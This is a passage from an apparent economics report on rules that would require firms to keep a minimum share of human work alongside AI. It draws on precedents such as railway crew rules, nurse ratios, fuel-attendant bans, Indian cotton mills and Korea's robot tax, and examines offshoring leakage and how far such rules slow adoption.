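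The jobs lost in Minnesota's mines after 1979 had not come back by the mid-1990s. Cobb (1996), in *Taconite keeps Minnesota's Iron Range working*, reports that the mines employed 16,000 people in 1979 and produced 54 million tons of taconite, the processed ore the mills use. By the mid-1990s, about 6,000 people produced 45 million tons, so output per worker had risen from roughly 3,400 tons to 7,500. At the 1979 rate, 45 million tons would have needed about 13,300 people, so lower output accounts for around 2,700 of the 10,000 lost jobs and higher productivity for around 7,300.

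Those 7,300 jobs would probably not have survived if the mines had kept the old rules. US mines were among those closest to closing, and the rules had supported extra jobs only while steel mills had nowhere cheaper to buy ore. The mills could now buy it from Brazil. The rules ended suddenly during a slump, when displaced miners had few other jobs to go to, whereas the firemen had years of notice and a negotiated payment. Ending the mines' rules gradually in the 1970s might have been easier on the miners, although neither they nor their employers had much reason to propose it while prices were high.

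AI is likely to bring this kind of competition sooner than diesel engines or Brazilian ore did, because distant rivals can sell office services without shipping anything.

### Why New Jersey still has petrol attendants

According to *Rail Labor Ordered to Negotiate Crew Size*, an article on train crews in the trade magazine Railway Age, no union has ever done more than slow new technology. New Jersey's petrol attendants have lasted longer than that would suggest. Their jobs depend on a state law that has banned drivers from filling their own tanks since 1949. In 1968, 23 states had such bans, according to Johnson and Romeo (*The Impact Of Self-Service Bans In The Retail Gasoline Market*, 2000), but by 1992 only New Jersey and Oregon did. Oregon relaxed its ban in 2018 and lifted it in 2023 (econlife, *Full Service Gasoline Stations*, 2026), leaving New Jersey as the only state with one.

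The ban on self-service gas raises prices slightly. The economist Vitor Melo used daily reports from individual stations between 2016 and 2019 to compare prices before and after Oregon let drivers in some counties pump their own gas. Prices in those counties fell by 4.4 cents a gallon, which saves a household with three drivers about $90 a year, according to Reason's *Study: Jersey Girls' Refusal To Pump Gas Is Costing Everyone a Lot of Money*. The Conversation's *Why Jersey girls and guys still don't pump their own gas* cites a similar earlier estimate of 3 to 5 cents.

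At 4.4 cents a gallon, drivers pay an extra $44,000 for every million gallons, about the yearly wage of one full-time attendant on $20 an hour. The ban on self-service therefore seems to cost roughly as much as the labour it requires. That cost does not grow much over time because, although attendants cost more each year as wages rise, self-service pumps do not keep getting cheaper, as AI does.

New Jersey's ban on self-service gas has survived competition because it applies to every station in the state and few drivers will go to Pennsylvania or New York for cheaper self-service. Many drivers also like having an attendant pump their gas. The Conversation quotes Governor Phil Murphy as saying in 2019 that trying to end the ban would be "political suicide".

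By 1992 close to 80 percent of petrol sold in the US was self-service, so most drivers with a choice preferred the lower price to having an attendant. New Jersey residents may value attendants more, but they have never had to choose because the state bans self-service. Johnson and Romeo found that New Jersey and Oregon, which both had bans, were slower to gain stations with convenience stores, so some of the attendants' jobs probably replaced jobs in shops.

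### When limits on growth went

India limited machinery instead of requiring workers. From the late 1960s the government reserved hundreds of products for small firms, defined as those whose investment in plant and machinery stayed below a set limit. It intended the policy to create jobs because it believed small workshops used more labour for each unit they produced. It later removed the reservations product by product.

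Martin, Nataraj and Harrison (2017) compared products opened to larger firms with those still reserved for small ones, using the staggered removal of the reservations. They found that ending the reservations increased employment overall. Firms that had been stuck at the size limit expanded, and new firms entered. In an earlier version of the paper (2014), they also found that employment and wages grew faster in districts where reserved products had been more important.

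The opposite happened in the iron ore mines, where jobs fell as restrictions ended. Demand elasticity could explain part of the difference. Steel mills did not need much more ore when it became cheaper to produce, whereas Indian manufacturers had a growing market and could sell more once they were free to expand.

The Indian result applies to AI only if growing firms still need people. Larger Indian factories had better machines than workshops, but they hired workers to run them. The Indian evidence is therefore strongest against rules for work that AI does only in part.

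### When the extra person helps

California's limits on how many patients a nurse may look after are a different kind of case, because no machine has made nurses unnecessary and the required workers do real work. The state passed the law in 1999, and in 2004 it became the first to enforce minimum nurse-to-patient ratios in acute-care hospitals, with a separate ratio for each type of ward.

Raja (2023), in *How do hospitals respond to input regulation?*, estimated that for each patient day in general care, California's nurse staffing law added 58 minutes of nursing time and raised the wage bill by 9 percent. Hospitals saved money on other staff, as did firms under the Saudi quotas. Between 2002 and 2004, hospitals employed more licensed nurses and fewer unlicensed nursing assistants, according to *Assessing the Impact of California's Nurse Staffing Ratios on Hospitals*. Giving trainees extra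 weight in a human share rule could likewise lead firms to replace other workers with them.

Whether patients benefited is harder to establish. The best-known study, *Implications of the California nurse staffing mandate for other states* (2010), led by the nursing researcher Linda Aiken, compared California in 2006 with Pennsylvania and New Jersey, which had no such law. It used a survey of 22,336 hospital nurses and patient discharge records. The ratios were associated with fewer deaths and with working conditions that make nurses more likely to stay, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *California's mandatory nurse staffing ratios*.

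A comparison at a single date cannot rule out that California's hospitals were already different before the law. Studies that looked for changes within California after the law have found less evidence that it had an effect. *Assessing the Impact of California's Nurse Staffing Ratios on Hospitals* cites early research that found no significant effect on the quality of care. A study summarized by the blog Healthcare Economist found no evident change in how long patients stayed. It also could not link the ratios to changes in hospitals' finances, which depended much more on government payment rates and the cost of making buildings safe in earthquakes. Becker's also mentions a 2013 study that found mixed effects on quality.

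The evidence from Queensland, Australia, is more favourable. A review published by the Royal College of Nursing (2025), a British nurses' union, reports that Queensland hospitals with minimum ratios had fewer deaths and shorter stays, and offset $70 million of costs. Infection Control Today's *Higher Nurse-Patient Standard Improves Staff Safety* describes research that links California's ratios to better safety for staff, but notes that researchers disagree about the effects on patients. National Nurses United, the union that campaigned for California's law, reports that the number of licensed nurses in the state grew by 84 percent, though some of that growth would have happened anyway. It also reports that hospital closures did not increase, so the fears of mass closures were wrong.

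More than 20 years later, the ratios are still in force. Hospitals have no competitors that can undercut them by treating Californians elsewhere, and patients and nurses both have reason to defend the law. The firemen lacked that support once their work had disappeared. A staffing mandate for AI would resemble the nurse ratios where the person catches errors or reassures a patient, and the firemen's rules where the person only watches a system that rarely fails.

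### Two people in the cab

US regulators face that question again in the debate over how many people a freight train needs. The firemen's jobs ended, but most trains still carry a conductor as well as an engineer. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements* (2024) made two people the legal minimum, with exceptions for certain one-person operations. The railroads sued, and on 11 August 2026 the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the rule by two votes to one in *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026).

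Opponents say the rule protects jobs in the name of safety. The railroads' trade body, the Association of American Railroads (2024), points out that the agency behind the rule dropped a similar one in 2019 after finding no evidence for it. The National Taxpayers Union's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds "Full Crew" Railroad Regulation, 2-1* argues that one-person trains have operated safely. The engineers' union, the Brotherhood of Locomotive Engineers and Trainmen, calls the court's ruling a victory for safety and credits the Trump administration for defending a rule it inherited from President Biden.

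For now the rule costs the largest railroads little. Vantuono, in *FRA Crew Size Rule*, notes that none of them ran one-person trains when it came out, because their union contracts already prevented it. The 1937 agreement also cost the railroads little at first, since they had few diesels when they signed it. The crew size rule will start to constrain the largest railroads if automatic controls improve enough for one person, or nobody, to run a train.

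Competition from trucks could put pressure on the two-person crew rule, as it did on the firemen's rule. Some commenters warned that the proposal would push freight onto the roads, which may be less safe. In *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements (New Technology and Automated Operations)*, the agency replies that the final rule costs less than the commenters assumed and that it expects no such shift. That forecast depends on trucks still needing drivers. If trucks could run without drivers while trains had to carry two people, railroads would lose business and crew members would lose their jobs, unless the law also required a person in each truck.

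A staffing mandate can make its own value hard to measure. If every large railroad must use two-person crews, researchers have no comparable one-person trains to study, and both sides can keep making untested claims about accident rates. Nationwide bans on self-service petrol create the same problem. Cato Institute's *Self-Service Bans and Gasoline Prices* explains that researchers have been unable to estimate the cost of the bans in Brazil, India and China because the policy has never changed. Melo could measure the cost in Oregon only because the state relaxed its ban in some counties first. A legislature that wanted to know whether people improved the work of AI systems could exempt some firms or regions at random and compare the results. The exceptions in the train rule may allow a similar comparison for railroads, although the trains they cover are mostly unlike the long freight trains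 at the centre of the dispute.

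## Whether work moves abroad

A country can impose a minimum human share only on firms under its jurisdiction. In the main example, a firm that must have people do 40 percent of its work spends $15.60 on each unit, while a foreign firm that uses only AI spends $6. Production can therefore shift to countries, firms or suppliers that the rule does not cover, which economists call leakage. If enough work shifts, the country can lose more jobs than the rule protects.

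### How work gets out

A firm that must keep a minimum share of human workers can lose orders when customers buy from foreign producers that face no such rule. Minnesota mines lost orders when Brazilian ore arrived, and some Saudi exporters below their hiring quota stopped exporting.

A firm can also move the covered jobs abroad. If the law counts only workers at home, the firm can close its home operation and produce with AI at a foreign subsidiary for $6 a unit. If the law counts staff worldwide, the firm can meet the 40 percent share with workers abroad. A unit costs $7.60 if those workers cost $10 an hour. Without the rule, AI would have done their work for $6 a unit, so this version of the rule would create jobs only in other countries.

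Finally, a firm can stay where it is and buy finished work, such as computer code or a settled insurance claim, from a foreign company that uses AI. This is probably the fastest way to avoid the requirement, because it needs only a contract. Firms could also avoid it by buying from domestic AI vendors, but inspectors can visit them.

Software work is the most likely to move abroad, since foreign suppliers can deliver code over the internet. Call centres are nearly as exposed, and many companies already run them abroad. Manufacturing is exposed too, but factories take years to build and goods cost money to ship. Care homes, local shops and building sites are sheltered because they have to be near their customers, though shops still compete with online sellers and builders can buy prefabricated sections made abroad.

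AI has so far mostly affected office work, which is easy to send abroad. A 40 percent minimum would therefore mainly constrain firms in industries exposed to AI, while most care homes and builders would already meet it.

### How much leakage cancels the gain

In the main example, the firm would employ nobody without a rule, so moving work abroad can reduce the number of jobs the rule creates but cannot make that number negative. The country can still lose the firm's profits, taxes and other staff.

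The risk to jobs is greater when people are still better at some tasks. In the earlier example where some tasks were harder to automate than others, a firm with no rule gave people half the work and spent $22.50 a unit. Suppose foreign firms have the same costs and no rule. The table shows how many sales the home firm could lose to them before it employed fewer people than it would without the rule. The last column assumes a demand elasticity of 4.

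| Required human share | Price above foreign rivals | Loss of sales that cancels the gain | Change in human work if elasticity is 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.3% | 17% | +14% |
| 70% | 5.3% | 29% | +14% |
| 80% | 12% | 38% | +2% |
| 90% | 21% | 44% | −17% |
| 100% | 33% | 50% | −37% |

A rule slightly stricter than firms' own choices can withstand considerable foreign competition. From the first row to the last, the price gap grows 25-fold, while the loss of sales the firm can absorb only triples.

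### Cotton mills in India and Japan

Indian cotton workers between the world wars resisted tending more machines, while Japanese mills steadily raised the number each worker tended. The two industries had started level. Around 1910, one mill worker in New England did as much work as nearly six in either India or Japan, according to Clark, in *Why Isn't the Whole World Developed?*

The table combines figures from *Labour repression & the Indo-Japanese divergence* (Pseudoerasmus 2017), a long survey by an economic history blogger, and *Unions, Wages and Labour Productivity* (Gupta 2006).

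| | India | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Spindles per spinner, about 1910 | 200 | 200 |
| Spindles per spinner, early 1930s | 200 | 600 |
| Power looms per weaver, early 1930s | 2 | 6 |
| Pounds of yarn per worker per hour, 1890–94 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Pounds of yarn per worker per hour, 1915–19 | 0.73 | 1.91 |
| Money wages, 1928–32 (1903–07 = 100) | 265 | 465 |
| Share of world cotton cloth exports, 1937 | 3% | 37% |

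Japan's share of India's cloth imports also rose, from 0.1 percent in 1914 to 45 percent in 1932, mostly by displacing British cloth.

Bombay's mill owners tried to respond by employing fewer people, each tending more machines for higher pay. Workers answered with general strikes in 1928 and 1929. A British expert hired by one company to reorganize its mills thought the workers preferred "half work for everybody rather than full work for a few". Some owners went ahead anyway, but higher wages absorbed most of the saving, and their profit rate was about 2 percent, compared with 1.7 percent at other mills. Automatic looms did not solve the problem either. Weavers in Madras would tend only four to six each, too few to cover the cost of such expensive machines, while weavers in Japan tended 20 to 25.

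Economic historians disagree about how much the workers' resistance mattered. Wolcott and Clark (1999), in *Why Nations Fail*, conclude that Bombay's managers did as well as they could and that the problem was how hard employees worked. But Gupta finds that mills in Bombay, where strikes were most common, used less labour per machine than mills elsewhere in India, by 26 percent in 1917 and 48 percent in 1929. If militant workers had held the mills back, Bombay's mills should have used more. Gupta argues that low wages had let mills overstaff, and that unions forced owners to become more efficient by pushing wages up. Poor management also played a part. For a long time, the agents who ran the mills earned commission on output instead of profit, so they had little reason to cut costs.

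The 48 percent figure probably overstates the difference, because strikes stopped much of Bombay's production in 1928 and 1929. By 1933 the average Bombay mill employed 31 percent more people on nearly the same machinery, and the gap had narrowed to 33 percent. Pseudoerasmus adds that a Japanese company failed to get weavers at its Indian mill to tend three or four looms, though Japanese mills in Shanghai doubled the number of machines per worker. This suggests that Indian management was not the only obstacle to giving each worker more machines.

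Others have proposed different causes. Gupta's *Work and Efficiency in Cotton Mills* raises the possibility that workers were too poorly fed to work harder. Roy's *Labour institutions, Japanese competition, and the crisis of cotton mills* (2008) examines a view from the time that the way mills organized labour led to high turnover and little training.

Gupta's figures imply, however, that employment in Indian mills rose by roughly half between 1917 and 1933, while Japanese mills were shedding workers. The Indian mills grew by replacing imported cloth in their home market, eventually behind protective tariffs, so Indian customers paid for some of those jobs through higher prices. The mills could not keep growing this way. *Labour relations & textiles* (Pseudoerasmus, 2017) cites an estimate by Wolcott that shutting out all imported cloth from 1921 would have made the industry at most 8 percent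 larger in 1938.

A minimum human share would be a legal requirement, whereas Indian workers imposed their limits through strikes. Japanese mills also gained partly by making their workers, mostly young women living in closely watched dormitories, work harder. Firms that use AI don't need that kind of control over their staff, so a gap between countries could open much faster than it did in cotton.

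### Firms that automate and their competitors

Firms that adopt industrial robots can take business from competitors in the same country. Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo (2020), in *Competing with Robots*, studied 55,390 French firms. The 598 that adopted robots between 2010 and 2015 accounted for a fifth of manufacturing employment. They became more productive and hired more people, while their competitors shrank. Across all the firms, robot adoption was associated with lower employment.

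*Robots and Firms* (Koch, Manuylov and Smolka, 2021) found a similar pattern among Spanish manufacturers. Within four years, robots raised a firm's output by 20 to 25 percent and its employment by about 10 percent, while firms without robots lost many jobs. The study accounted for the fact that firms that bought robots were often already larger and more productive, which would exaggerate the benefit in a simple comparison.

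If one country limited automation at its firms while others automated, its firms would be in the position of the French competitors that shrank, and the new jobs at growing firms would be abroad. But the French result also gives supporters of a share rule an argument for countries to adopt it together. If automation reduces total employment even though the firms that adopt it grow, a rule covering all the competing firms could preserve jobs that a rule in one country would lose.

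The evidence applies only partly to AI. Robots mostly affect factories, which already faced strong foreign competition, whereas hospitals and schools have few foreign rivals.

### A charge at the border

A government could try to protect covered firms by charging for imports made with too little human work. Raising the foreign price of $6 to the home price of $15.60 would require a charge of $9.60, or 160 percent. If the cost of AI fell to $1, the home firm would spend $12.60 and the charge would have to be 1,160 percent. A mild rule would need a much smaller charge. In the example with varied tasks, a 12 percent charge would offset an 80 percent human share.

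The nearest precedent is the European Union's carbon border charge, which importers of steel, cement, aluminium, fertilizer, hydrogen and electricity have owed since January 2026 for the carbon emitted in producing those goods. The rate is based on the price European producers pay for their own emissions, and importers can deduct any carbon price already paid abroad.

A share rule alone sets no price that a customs office could apply to imports, but one with tradable credits would. In the main example, the credit for one missing hour of human work would be priced at $24, the difference in hourly cost between a person and AI. A unit made entirely by AI falls 0.4 hours short, so its importer would owe $9.60. If people had done a quarter of the work, the importer would owe $3.60. A flat 160 percent charge would apply equally to both units, and would fall even on foreign firms that used no AI.

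Digital services are harder to put duties on than steel because they don't pass through customs. Governments also have little experience of doing so, partly because members of the World Trade Organization agreed in 1998 not to put duties on electronic transmissions and have renewed that agreement many times. Governments could collect the money, since foreign companies already pay European value added tax on digital services they sell to consumers there. But a supplier would have far more to gain from hiding sales at a rate of 160 percent than at the usual value added tax rate of about 20 percent.

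Verification would be the bigger problem. The EU can assign a standard carbon figure to a ton of steel when a producer supplies no data. Software has no equivalent standard figure, because AI may have written all of one program while people wrote most of a similar one. Perhaps only the foreign supplier knows which is which.

Even if foreign firms reported honestly, costs would not be equal. A foreign firm that met the same 40 percent share with workers paid $10 an hour would owe nothing under the credit system and could still sell at $7.60. Closing that gap would also require a charge for low wages, which most governments would regard as an ordinary tariff.

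A border charge also doesn't help exporters. The home firm would still have to sell abroad at $15.60 while its rivals sell at $6, unless the government refunded $9.60 on each exported unit. Europe launched its carbon charge without such a refund.

The U.S. Senate's *HIRE Act* (2025), which Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio introduced in September 2025, is the closest US proposal to a border charge on services. It would put a 25 percent tax on payments that American businesses make to foreign suppliers for services that benefit American consumers. Businesses could not deduct the payment or the tax from their taxable profits. At the 21 percent federal corporate tax rate, the $6 unit bought from abroad would cost as much after tax as a deductible service priced at $9.50, still well below $15.60. The tax would apply equally to suppliers that use AI and those that employ people, but not to consumers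 who buy directly from a foreign AI company.

Bloomberg Government's *Week in Insights* (2025) calls the tax in effect a tariff on services and warns that it would raise firms' technology costs because trained American replacements are not immediately available. An attempt to pass the bill by unanimous consent failed, according to McDermott's *HIRE Act would significantly impact outsourcing payments* (2025).

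A token tax charged where the customer uses the AI would avoid part of this problem. A tax on data centres' electricity would not, and Faivre and Cen warn that it could push computing overseas. But a token tax would not cover work done abroad and delivered finished. If the claims office sent its paperwork to a foreign processor that charged $5 a claim, the office would use no AI itself, so it would have no tokens to tax.

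### Call centres

Call centres show why legislators have started to treat AI and offshoring together. If a person costs $30 an hour at home and $10 abroad, and AI costs $6, firms would respond to a limit on AI alone by moving the work abroad, and to a limit on offshoring alone by using AI.

Senators Ruben Gallego of Arizona and Jim Justice of West Virginia introduced a bill in July 2025 that addresses both offshoring and AI. Justice said callers should not be left with "AI robots" or sent to someone on the other side of the world, according to his office's *Senator Justice, Senator Gallego Introduce Bipartisan Keep Call Centers in America Act* (2025). The bill limits offshoring much more strictly than AI. Under the U.S. Senate's *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025* (2025), an employer with at least 50 call-centre staff would have to give 120 days' notice before moving 30 percent or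 more of a centre's call volume abroad, or pay up to $10,000 for each day of violation. The government would also put the employer on a public list for up to five years and bar it from federal grants and guaranteed loans. None of these rules would apply to an employer that replaced the same staff with AI.

Companies that use AI would instead have to tell callers so at the start, and transfer anyone who asked to a person in the US. In effect, customers would set the minimum human share. If 20 percent of callers asked for a person, people would have to handle 20 percent of calls. The share would fall as AI improved and fewer callers asked for a person, so the rule would protect the quality of service better than it would protect jobs.

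The Communications Workers of America, a union that represents call-centre staff, says the bill addresses "the growing threats posed by artificial intelligence and offshoring", according to *Gallego, Justice Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, from the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. The U.S. Senate referred the bill to its commerce committee on the day it was introduced. In autumn 2026 the union was still campaigning for it and for two anti-offshoring bills in Michigan, according to *CWA on Call Centers and Ohio AFL-CIO on Election Prep*, from America's Work Force Union Podcast. Texas, Louisiana and New York already have similar laws, according to the podcast.

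A proposed California law, AB 1609, would require companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue to let callers speak to a human, according to MATR's *Proposed Calif. law prioritizes human customer service agents over AI* (2026). The bill does not limit offshoring, so a company could meet the requirement with staff in another country.

In *Improving Customer Service and Protecting Consumers Through Onshoring* (2026), the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates US phone and cable companies, proposed capping the percentage of customer service calls that a company handles abroad. It asked whether 30 percent would be the right cap, whether to count incoming and outgoing calls separately, whether to measure compliance yearly or daily, and how long companies need to adjust. A rule setting a minimum share of human workers would raise the same questions.

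The union says the FCC proposal fails to address the main threat to jobs, according to Fierce Network's *FCC wants to crack down on offshore call centers*. Suppose a company handles 60 of every 100 calls abroad and 40 in the US. It could meet a 30 percent cap on calls handled abroad by moving 30 of them to the US. If calls answered by AI counted towards the total but not as foreign, it could have AI answer those 30 instead and hire nobody.

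### Large markets and joint rules

Supporters of a share rule reply that work moving abroad is a smaller problem for a large economy. Imports equal about a seventh of economic output in the US, but far more in a small trading country such as Ireland. Foreign firms also want access to a large market, so its government can set conditions. The FCC could set such conditions because phone and cable companies need its permission to operate. Similar conditions could apply to insurers and banks, although they could still send paperwork abroad unless the law counted their suppliers' work.

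India's cotton mills only partly support this reply. A large home market protected by tariffs kept many people in work, but the mills lost nearly all their export trade.

A rule adopted jointly by several countries would add more human work, because customers would have fewer exempt firms to switch to. If most of the home firm's rivals came under the same rule and its demand elasticity fell from 4 to 1, requiring an 80 percent human share would increase the firm's human work by 43 percent instead of 2 percent.

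Irwin and colleagues recommend that countries form coalitions to impose token taxes. They expect the US and China, which dominate AI, to resist taxes that smaller countries impose alone. The US has already threatened tariffs against countries that refused to drop their taxes on digital services. But the EU passed its data protection law and its AI Act despite American opposition. A coalition with a market as large as the EU's would be harder to threaten.

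If several countries adopt the rule together, a country that stays out gains customers from those that join. The more expensive the rule, the larger that gain, so a strict human share would give every member a reason to leave. Countries that export office services, such as India and the Philippines, would also have reason to object if the rule counted only workers in the customer's country, because it would move work away from their people as well as from AI.

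## How far such rules slow adoption

A minimum human share rule could slow the spread of AI in work that cannot easily move abroad. The length of the delay depends on whether the rule caps automation, makes each step of it more expensive, or leaves firms waiting until they know what the law allows.

### A ceiling, a higher cost and a wait

Suppose a firm would automate 10 percent of its work each year until it had automated 90 percent. The table compares this path with three others. In the first, the law requires a 40 percent human share. In the second, a tax delays each step by two years. In the third, the firm waits two years for a legal question to be settled and then automates twice as fast until it catches up.

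| Year | No rule | 40% human share | Tax | Legal wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 40% | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| 6 | 60% | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| 8 | 80% | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| 10 | 90% | 60% | 80% | 90% |

The minimum share has no effect for six years and then stops automation for as long as the law lasts. The tax slows the firm's automation from the start but does not stop it, and the legal wait makes no difference after year four.

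The delay from a tax depends on how fast AI gets cheaper. A firm automates a task once AI costs less than a person, so a tax postpones that moment until the price has fallen enough to offset it. If the price falls by a fraction f each year, a tax at rate t delays each step by

ln(1 + t) / −ln(1 − f) years

A 10 percent tax on AI delays each step of adoption by about three months if the price of AI falls 30 percent a year, and by nearly two years if it falls 5 percent a year. A minimum share of human workers acts as an implicit tax on AI, but falling prices never offset this tax because it grows as AI gets cheaper.

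Legal uncertainty gives a firm reason to delay automation only if installation costs a lot compared with the savings. Suppose a bill that would force the claims office to undo its automation has an even chance of passing in a year. Automating now would save the office $1.44 million in the first year but risk wasting the installation cost. Waiting is worthwhile only if installation costs more than $2.88 million, because an even chance of losing that amount is an expected loss of $1.44 million. Office software usually costs much less to install than a robot production line, so a pending bill would probably delay it less.

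Investors can also hold back because they are unsure what AI will be able to do. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI development affects the economy, can include this uncertainty, which Epoch AI expects to reduce investment and slow automation. The model does not cover legal uncertainty.

### South Korea's smaller tax credit

The best-measured case of a government making automation more expensive is a South Korean tax change that Faivre and Cen call the first "robot tax". Since 2002, firms had been able to deduct part of the cost of robots and other automated equipment from their tax bills. In 2018 the government cut this credit from 5 to 3 percent of the cost for medium-sized firms and from 3 to 1 percent for large ones, but left it at 7 percent for small firms. A $100,000 robot then cost a medium-sized firm $97,000 after the credit instead of $95,000, an increase of about 2 percent.

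*Essays on the real Effects of Taxation* (Braun, 2026) includes a study of the change, written with four co-authors. The researchers could treat the cut as a natural experiment because the new government made it to help small firms compete, not in response to how many robots firms were buying. They used data from 2014 to 2021 to compare Korean industries with the same industries in Japan, and larger Korean firms with similar ones that kept the full credit.

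After the cut, Korean industries installed 28 to 30 percent fewer robots a year than their Japanese counterparts. At that rate, firms would take about 14 years to install the robots they would otherwise have installed in ten. The affected firms' investment in fixed assets fell by about 3 percent of their total assets, relative to firms that kept the full credit. The whole fall came from firms that probably had trouble raising money, judging by their size and age.

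These effects are surprisingly large for a 2 percent rise in cost. Other studies have also found strong responses to small tax changes. In one that Braun cites, investment fell by 17 to 20 percent after a government ended a depreciation allowance worth, by her figures, about as much to a firm as the lost Korean credit. But according to tax records, only about a quarter of large Korean firms used the automation credit. If those firms alone had caused the fall in investment, each would have had to cut investment by about 12 percent of its assets, twice what the average firm in the sample invested in a year. The Korean government also reduced large firms' credits for research and safety equipment, and firms may have expected further changes. The automation credit therefore probably explains only part of the fall.

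The evidence on jobs is weaker. Firms with easier access to finance employed about 4 percent more people after the cut, but their total pay hardly rose, which suggests that they mainly hired low-paid workers. Across all affected firms, the increase was too small to distinguish from zero. An earlier version of the study, by Holtmann, Braun and colleagues, reported without this qualification that affected firms increased employment. Braun also cites a study by Kang and others, which found a 3.8 percent gain in employment among firms of a certain size and a fall in earnings per worker.

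Sales and profits rose at the firms with easier access to finance, so the old credit had probably encouraged them to buy robots that were barely worth having. Removing a subsidy for such machines is much cheaper than forbidding a firm to use AI that does a job for a fifth of the cost. Japan, by contrast, introduced a tax credit for productivity-enhancing equipment, and Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito (2024) found in *Robots on Sale* that eligible firms adopted more robots.

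The Korean results probably overstate how much a similar tax would slow AI. The average price of Korean-made robots stayed at about $22,000 from 2017 to 2019, so falling prices did not offset the smaller tax credit. If AI got 30 percent cheaper each year, a 2 percent rise in its cost would delay each step of adoption by only about three weeks.

### When dismissing people costs more

Evidence from the US suggests that job protection laws can speed up automation, even though they raise the cost of replacing people. Starting in the 1970s, courts in many states made it easier for workers to sue over unfair dismissal. The states did so at different times, so researchers could compare firms in states that had changed their rules with firms in states that had not.

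Autor, Kerr and Kugler (2007), in *Does Employment Protection Reduce Productivity?*, found that after these rulings firms hired and dismissed fewer people, and fewer new firms opened. Manufacturing plants used more capital per worker, but their total factor productivity (output relative to all the labour and capital they used) fell. Bena, Ortiz-Molina and Simintzi (2022), in *Shielding Firm Value*, found that firms patented more new production methods after dismissal became more costly.

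Both results make sense if firms see each new employee as a long commitment. Suppose dismissing a clerk costs the claims office a year's pay, or $60,000. AI saves $48,000 a year on each job, so the office recovers the cost in 15 months and probably still dismisses its current clerks. But the dismissal cost also makes the office more reluctant to hire another clerk, and it may buy software instead. Protecting existing workers can therefore lead firms to automate new work sooner.

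A minimum human share works differently from job protection, because a firm that buys more AI must also employ more people. A rule based on past headcount could have the same perverse effect as job protection if the government updated the baseline each year. Every person a firm hired would then increase the number it had to keep, so firms would have reason to meet new orders with AI. These are inferences from the US findings, which predate modern AI and concern laws much milder than a strict share rule.

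### A person in every driverless car

Driverless taxis are the clearest current test of whether a staffing mandate can keep an automated service out of a market. If every car must carry a paid driver, the operator pays for both the driver and the automated equipment, so it cannot save money by automating.

The Minneapolis city council passed such a rule in autumn 2026. The proposal, Workers Drive Minneapolis, required a licensed driver within immediate reach of the controls at all times (Hughes, *Minneapolis Proposes Requiring A Human Behind The Wheel In Waymos*, 2026). Companies would have had to pay these "safety monitors" at least the minimum wage (Rogelberg, *Minneapolis is pushing for drivers to sit behind the wheel of Waymos*, 2026). Supporters cited safety and the jobs of Uber and Lyft drivers (MPR News, *As Waymo test-driving continues, Minneapolis considers autonomous vehicle restrictions*,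 2026). Waymo, the largest US operator of driverless taxis, called the proposal "a de facto ban on autonomous vehicles". If Waymo was right, the rule would have protected existing drivers by keeping the company away, but would have created few jobs for monitors.

Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed the ordinance (CBS News, *Minneapolis Mayor Jacob Frey vetoes driverless rideshare ordinance*). On 15 October the council failed to override the veto in a 7–5 vote (CBS News, *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance*). Supporters plan to try again (MPR News, *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules*, 2026).

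Elsewhere, opponents have kept driverless taxis out by stopping governments from legalizing them. In February 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, withdrew a proposal to allow them outside New York City, according to IT之家's *纽约叫停自动驾驶出租车扩张计划，Waymo 表示失望* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report. In September, a new group backed by Waymo began campaigning to bring self-driving cars to the state (Jefferson, *Waymo-Backed Group Wrangles Big Names to Sell Albany on Self-Driving Cars*, 2026).

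In spring 2026, the Massachusetts governor's office dropped a similar provision in an economic development bill that would in effect have licensed companies such as Waymo to operate. It did so after opposition from labour groups, including a union that represents more than 70,000 app drivers, according to Wilkins (*Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*, 2026). In October, drivers' unions in Cambridge, next to Boston, rallied against Waymo, and several groups warned a committee there about risks to jobs and safety (Petersen, *Drivers' unions rally against Waymo*, 2026).

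California regulators, by contrast, license taxis with nobody in the driver's seat, and Waymo carries passengers in San Francisco and Los Angeles. Governor Newsom also vetoed bills in 2023 and 2024 that would have required a person in heavy driverless trucks.

In June 2026 Waymo was operating in ten US cities but was still shut out of New York, the largest (Popa 2026, *New York City has defeated Waymo*). Law and politics can therefore keep a service out of a large market for years, but this case does not show how much they slow adoption nationally. Waymo chooses where to launch, and it would probably have started in places with good weather and friendly regulators anyway. Minneapolis has no operator rule in force, yet in September Waymo was still only testing there, with a person in the driver's seat. If the company can build only a limited number of cars each year, it may respond to a ban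 in one city by deploying them in another.

The delay could also end quickly. A company that tests its cars while it waits for permission can start carrying passengers soon after the law changes, like the firm in the table that catches up after a legal wait. But a staffing mandate can last for decades, as the rules on railway crews did, if well-organized workers defend it.

### Automating early and starting new firms

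Firms can automate between a law's passage and its start date. California's SB 947, the law on automated dismissals, takes effect nine months after Newsom signed it. If a share rule with the same gap required firms to keep the headcount they had on the day it took effect, the claims office could cut its staff from 60 to 30 in those nine months and then have to keep only 30. The rule would then have brought the job losses forward. A legislature could prevent this by basing the requirement on headcount from before it introduced the bill.

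A rule based on humans' current share of work gives firms less reason to rush to automate before it takes effect, because they would have to reverse any automation beyond the limit. They might still rush if the law exempted systems already in use. But firms do not always rush before a policy change. Korean firms could have bought robots before the tax credit shrank in 2018, but the number of new robots was already falling in 2017.

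Exempt new firms can weaken a rule more gradually. Suppose every existing firm in an industry keeps a 40 percent human share, as the rule requires, while new firms use only AI and gain another 5 percent of the market each year. After eight years, the new firms have 40 percent of the market, and people do 24 percent of the industry's work. Autor, Kerr and Kugler found fewer new firms after US courts strengthened job protection, but those rulings covered new firms too. A share rule that exempted new firms would probably encourage more of them to start.

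A rule that compared a firm's staff with its past headcount would barely affect Waymo, which built its service around driverless cars. Rules that apply to each vehicle avoid this problem, since a requirement for a driver in every car would apply to Waymo and to an old taxi company alike.

### How much delay helps workers

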